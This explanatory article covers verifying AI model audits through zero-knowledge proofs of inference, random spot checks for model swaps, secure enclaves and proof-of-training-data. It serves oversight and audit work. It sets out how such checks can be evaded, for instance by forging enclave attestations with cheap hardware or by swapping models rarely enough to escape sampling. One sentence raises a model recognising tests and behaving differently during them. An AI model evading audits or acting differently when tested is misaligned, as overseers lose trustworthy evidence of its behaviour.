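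The proof requires exact arithmetic, but the chips that run ordinary chatbots round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Most proof systems avoid this problem by replacing the model with a close copy that uses only whole numbers.

### From image classifiers to a 400-billion-parameter model

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit. The trainer first commits to a hidden dataset and a hidden set of weights, and proves that it trained the weights honestly on that dataset. Someone else then sends a question in the form of a program, such as "does the dataset contain any of these 500 papers?", and receives the answer with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against an attacker who has planted harmful examples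 in the data. The paper's models were image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, far smaller than a current chatbot.

For large language models, the computation required seemed prohibitive until very recently. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called it prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, or weights. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which generates proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation.

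Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

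Two other systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generates proofs for replies from three open-weight Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an independent researcher's attempt to prove samples of a model's ordinary computation without replacing that computation with a whole-number copy. The developers reported the figures below themselves, each using a single graphics chip, but the chips differ.

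| System | Largest full demonstration described | Time to make a proof | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per reply | 8 MB | 0.01 seconds | That is the aim, but part of the argument is unfinished |

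FlashProve would be practical for the auditor's 1,000 requests. If each request and reply filled the 1,024-token limit, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to make the proofs. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and a computer running 24 threads would check them in under five hours.

Proving every reply to customers would add a lot of computation. Help Net Security reports FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the chip time of running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as its own version of the computation. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is trivial for an audit but probably too much for a free chatbot.

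### The model in the proof and the model in use

A bigger difficulty for the refusal test is that FlashProve's whole-number model differs slightly from the model people use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Solberg notes that FlashProve's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout, so Ticong's result is less surprising than it sounds.

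The score of 970 would therefore belong to the whole-number model. The developer could serve that version to everybody, with some loss of quality. Solberg measured the loss for Sable. Its version of Qwen2.5-32B got 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. He didn't measure refusals, which could change by more or less.

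FlashProve has narrower gaps too. By default each proof covers a single token, which isn't enough to establish that a whole reply was a refusal. Ticong reports that checking every token didn't measurably affect speed, but the rule available for this is looser and allows some departures from the model's top choice. Most chatbots choose tokens at random, and FlashProve can't verify that the developer did this in the way it promised. It also accepts a reply that someone cut short. Sable checks both the random choices and the stopping point. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

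Those proofs are still useful when a company hosts somebody else's open model. A customer can download the weights, compute the fingerprint and check that the host didn't substitute a cheaper version.

Faulty software could also accept a false proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security. Infobae reports that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in Claude.

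### Catching a swap with 300 checks

The developer doesn't have to prove every reply to discourage it from switching models after the test. It can publish a commitment to each day's replies, after which the auditor picks some at random and demands proofs. Suppose 1% of the replies secretly came from another model. By the same arithmetic as for rare dangerous answers, the chance that 300 random checks catch at least one swapped reply is

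1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

The number of checks the auditor needs barely depends on the total number of replies, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion replies as for a million. It does depend heavily on how common the swaps are. For the same 95% chance of catching a swap, the auditor would need only 29 checks if 10% of the replies were swapped, but about 3,000 if 0.1% were.

The developer must not know in advance which replies the auditor will check. If the auditor sent its own requests from a recognisable account, the developer could answer those honestly and cheat everyone else. The auditor must also count a missing proof as a failure. Even with these precautions, random checks are likely to catch a developer that saves money by using a cheaper model on many requests, but unlikely to catch one that uses a different model for a single customer. If a swap affected one reply in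 a million, 300 random checks would miss it 99.97% of the time.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use selective checks of this kind in *IMMACULATE* to look for substituted models, excessive compression and overbilling. Song applies the same arithmetic to pieces of the computation behind a single reply. If half of the pieces were bad, five samples would include at least one bad piece 97% of the time.

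FlashProve-Next nevertheless takes 105 samples from each of three pools, because a developer that derives the random choices itself could keep making new versions of the proof until the samples missed every error. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2<sup>−40</sup>, so each attempt must have less than a 1 in 2<sup>104</sup> chance of succeeding. If an outsider supplied the randomness, about half as many samples would be enough. Because the proof checks only samples, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass at the default settings. Song reasons that most real cheating, such as using a smaller model, affects nearly all of the computation. Catching a developer that got only 10% of it wrong would take more than six times as many samples.

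An auditor that already has the weights can use checks that need much less computation. *TOPLOC* records a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The auditor can also rerun the request and compare the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software can predict and reproduce a graphics chip's rounding exactly, so a developer could no longer plausibly blame rounding for a small difference. An auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights can use either method only on hardware that keeps them hidden.

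### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can run a program on hidden data and certify which program ran. This certification is called remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

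In the example, the developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave and the auditor sends its encrypted requests. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a signed statement that the model with this fingerprint refused 970 of 1,000 requests. This protects the auditor's requests better than FlashProve does, because a developer has to read the requests to make a proof. So the auditor could reuse them on next year's model. The enclave can also run ordinary floating-point software at close to normal speed.

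*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety benchmarks, with a prototype that tested versions of Llama 3.1. A user can later check that a running model has the same fingerprint as the one that passed. OpenMined, a nonprofit that Trask leads, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test whether two wary organisations could work together this way. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and public biology questions in place of sensitive ones, so little was at risk if the enclave failed.

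Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* proposes using protected hardware in everyday service to secure the model's weights and users' data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes a June 2025 design in which a server releases the decryption keys only if every stage of the machine's start-up matches its expected fingerprint. Its designers called it "just a sketch". The post also points out that in commercial services, the best evidence a company can usually show an auditor today is a log of requests and replies, and that Amazon's Bedrock service has this logging switched off by default.

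Enclaves are weakest against somebody who can physically touch the machine, and in an AI audit that is usually the developer. BadRAM used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module report a false size, which bypassed the memory protection in AMD's enclaves. In 2025, TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept data passing between processor and memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. The researchers could then forge attestations, including ones that falsely showed an AI workload running on a protected NVIDIA chip.

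With a forged attestation, a developer could run a more cautious model, or no model at all, and still produce a valid-looking certificate for 970 refusals. noze quotes NVIDIA's documentation as excluding "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its H100 protection. Putting the machines in a building that neither side controls would help, as would seals and cameras. The auditor would still depend on the chip manufacturer, a remaining weakness that *Attestable Audits* acknowledges.

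*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to trust hardware and the evidence must last. It recommends sampling for a constant stream of requests, and enclaves where people already trust the hardware. For the refusal test, an enclave in a neutral building currently seems more practical because it can test the floating-point model that customers use.

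### Checking how a model was trained

None of these checks reveals what data the model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a proof-of-training-data, a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights.

The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the code, the data in training order, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). It commits to this record so that it can't rewrite the record later. The verifier chooses a stretch between two checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the listed data and compares the result with the later one. If the developer had secretly added material on nerve agents during that stretch, the result would differ from the later checkpoint by more than rounding error.

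The starting weights and the order of the data usually depend on a random number called a seed. A developer that could choose the seed might try many until it found one it liked, or make up starting weights with something already hidden in them. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to the seed in advance, in a way the verifier can check.

Rerunning enough of the training to catch cheating reliably is expensive. Suppose the record divides training into 1,000 equal stretches and the developer cheated in ten of them. Rerunning 30 random stretches would use 3% of the original compute but catch the cheating only about 26% of the time. Rerunning 300 would catch it 97% of the time but use 30% of the original compute, which would cost an enormous sum for a leading model.

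Another test takes less computation than rerunning training. It relies on the fact that models temporarily overfit, meaning they do unusually well on examples they have just seen, but less so as training continues. If a checkpoint does no better on the data listed just before it than on similar data listed for later, the record is probably false. The verifier can run this test on many checkpoints and rerun training only for the suspicious ones. In experiments, the methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known ways of forging records under an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning.

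The overfitting test needs enough data to produce a visible difference, so it detects a large omission better than it detects a handful of planted examples. The verifier also has to see the data and the checkpoints, which are among developers' most closely guarded secrets. Running the checks in an enclave could keep them secret, but enclaves have the weaknesses described above.

Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the training data completely, but they are much less advanced for training than for replies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey, reports that researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. Kaizen, one of the systems it covers, combines the proofs of many training steps into one. It needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image classifier with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly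 three years. The classifier is also 40,000 times smaller than the model FlashProve handles.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of the refusal test would establish that certain weights produced 1,000 particular replies, 970 of which were refusals. It would not show whether the requests were a good test, and it would be equally valid if the auditor had written 1,000 crude requests that any model would refuse. Even with well-chosen requests, 970 refusals out of 1,000 is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 96% to 98%, and the other 30 replies could include detailed instructions for a weapon.

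The committed weights may also be only part of the product. Customers may get the same weights with a different hidden prompt, or without a filter that was on during the test. Song's design includes hidden prompts in the commitment for this reason. Checking that the weights match doesn't help if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

The fingerprint has to be public and the same for everyone. Otherwise a developer could show the auditor one fingerprint and its customers another, and give both valid proofs.

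A developer could pass every check on its chatbot while running a more dangerous model on other machines. If companies or countries agree to slow down, *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests, developers and governments might want credible evidence from one another that they had limited high-risk work. A proof about one reply doesn't provide that evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to account for everything a set of chips does. Inspectors would check random samples of committed records, mostly by recomputing them, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup for when they mature. The design adds isolated networks, physical monitoring, memory wiping and resource accounting, much like the hardware checks at the highest AI Assurance Level. It would still miss chips that were not disclosed to the inspectors.
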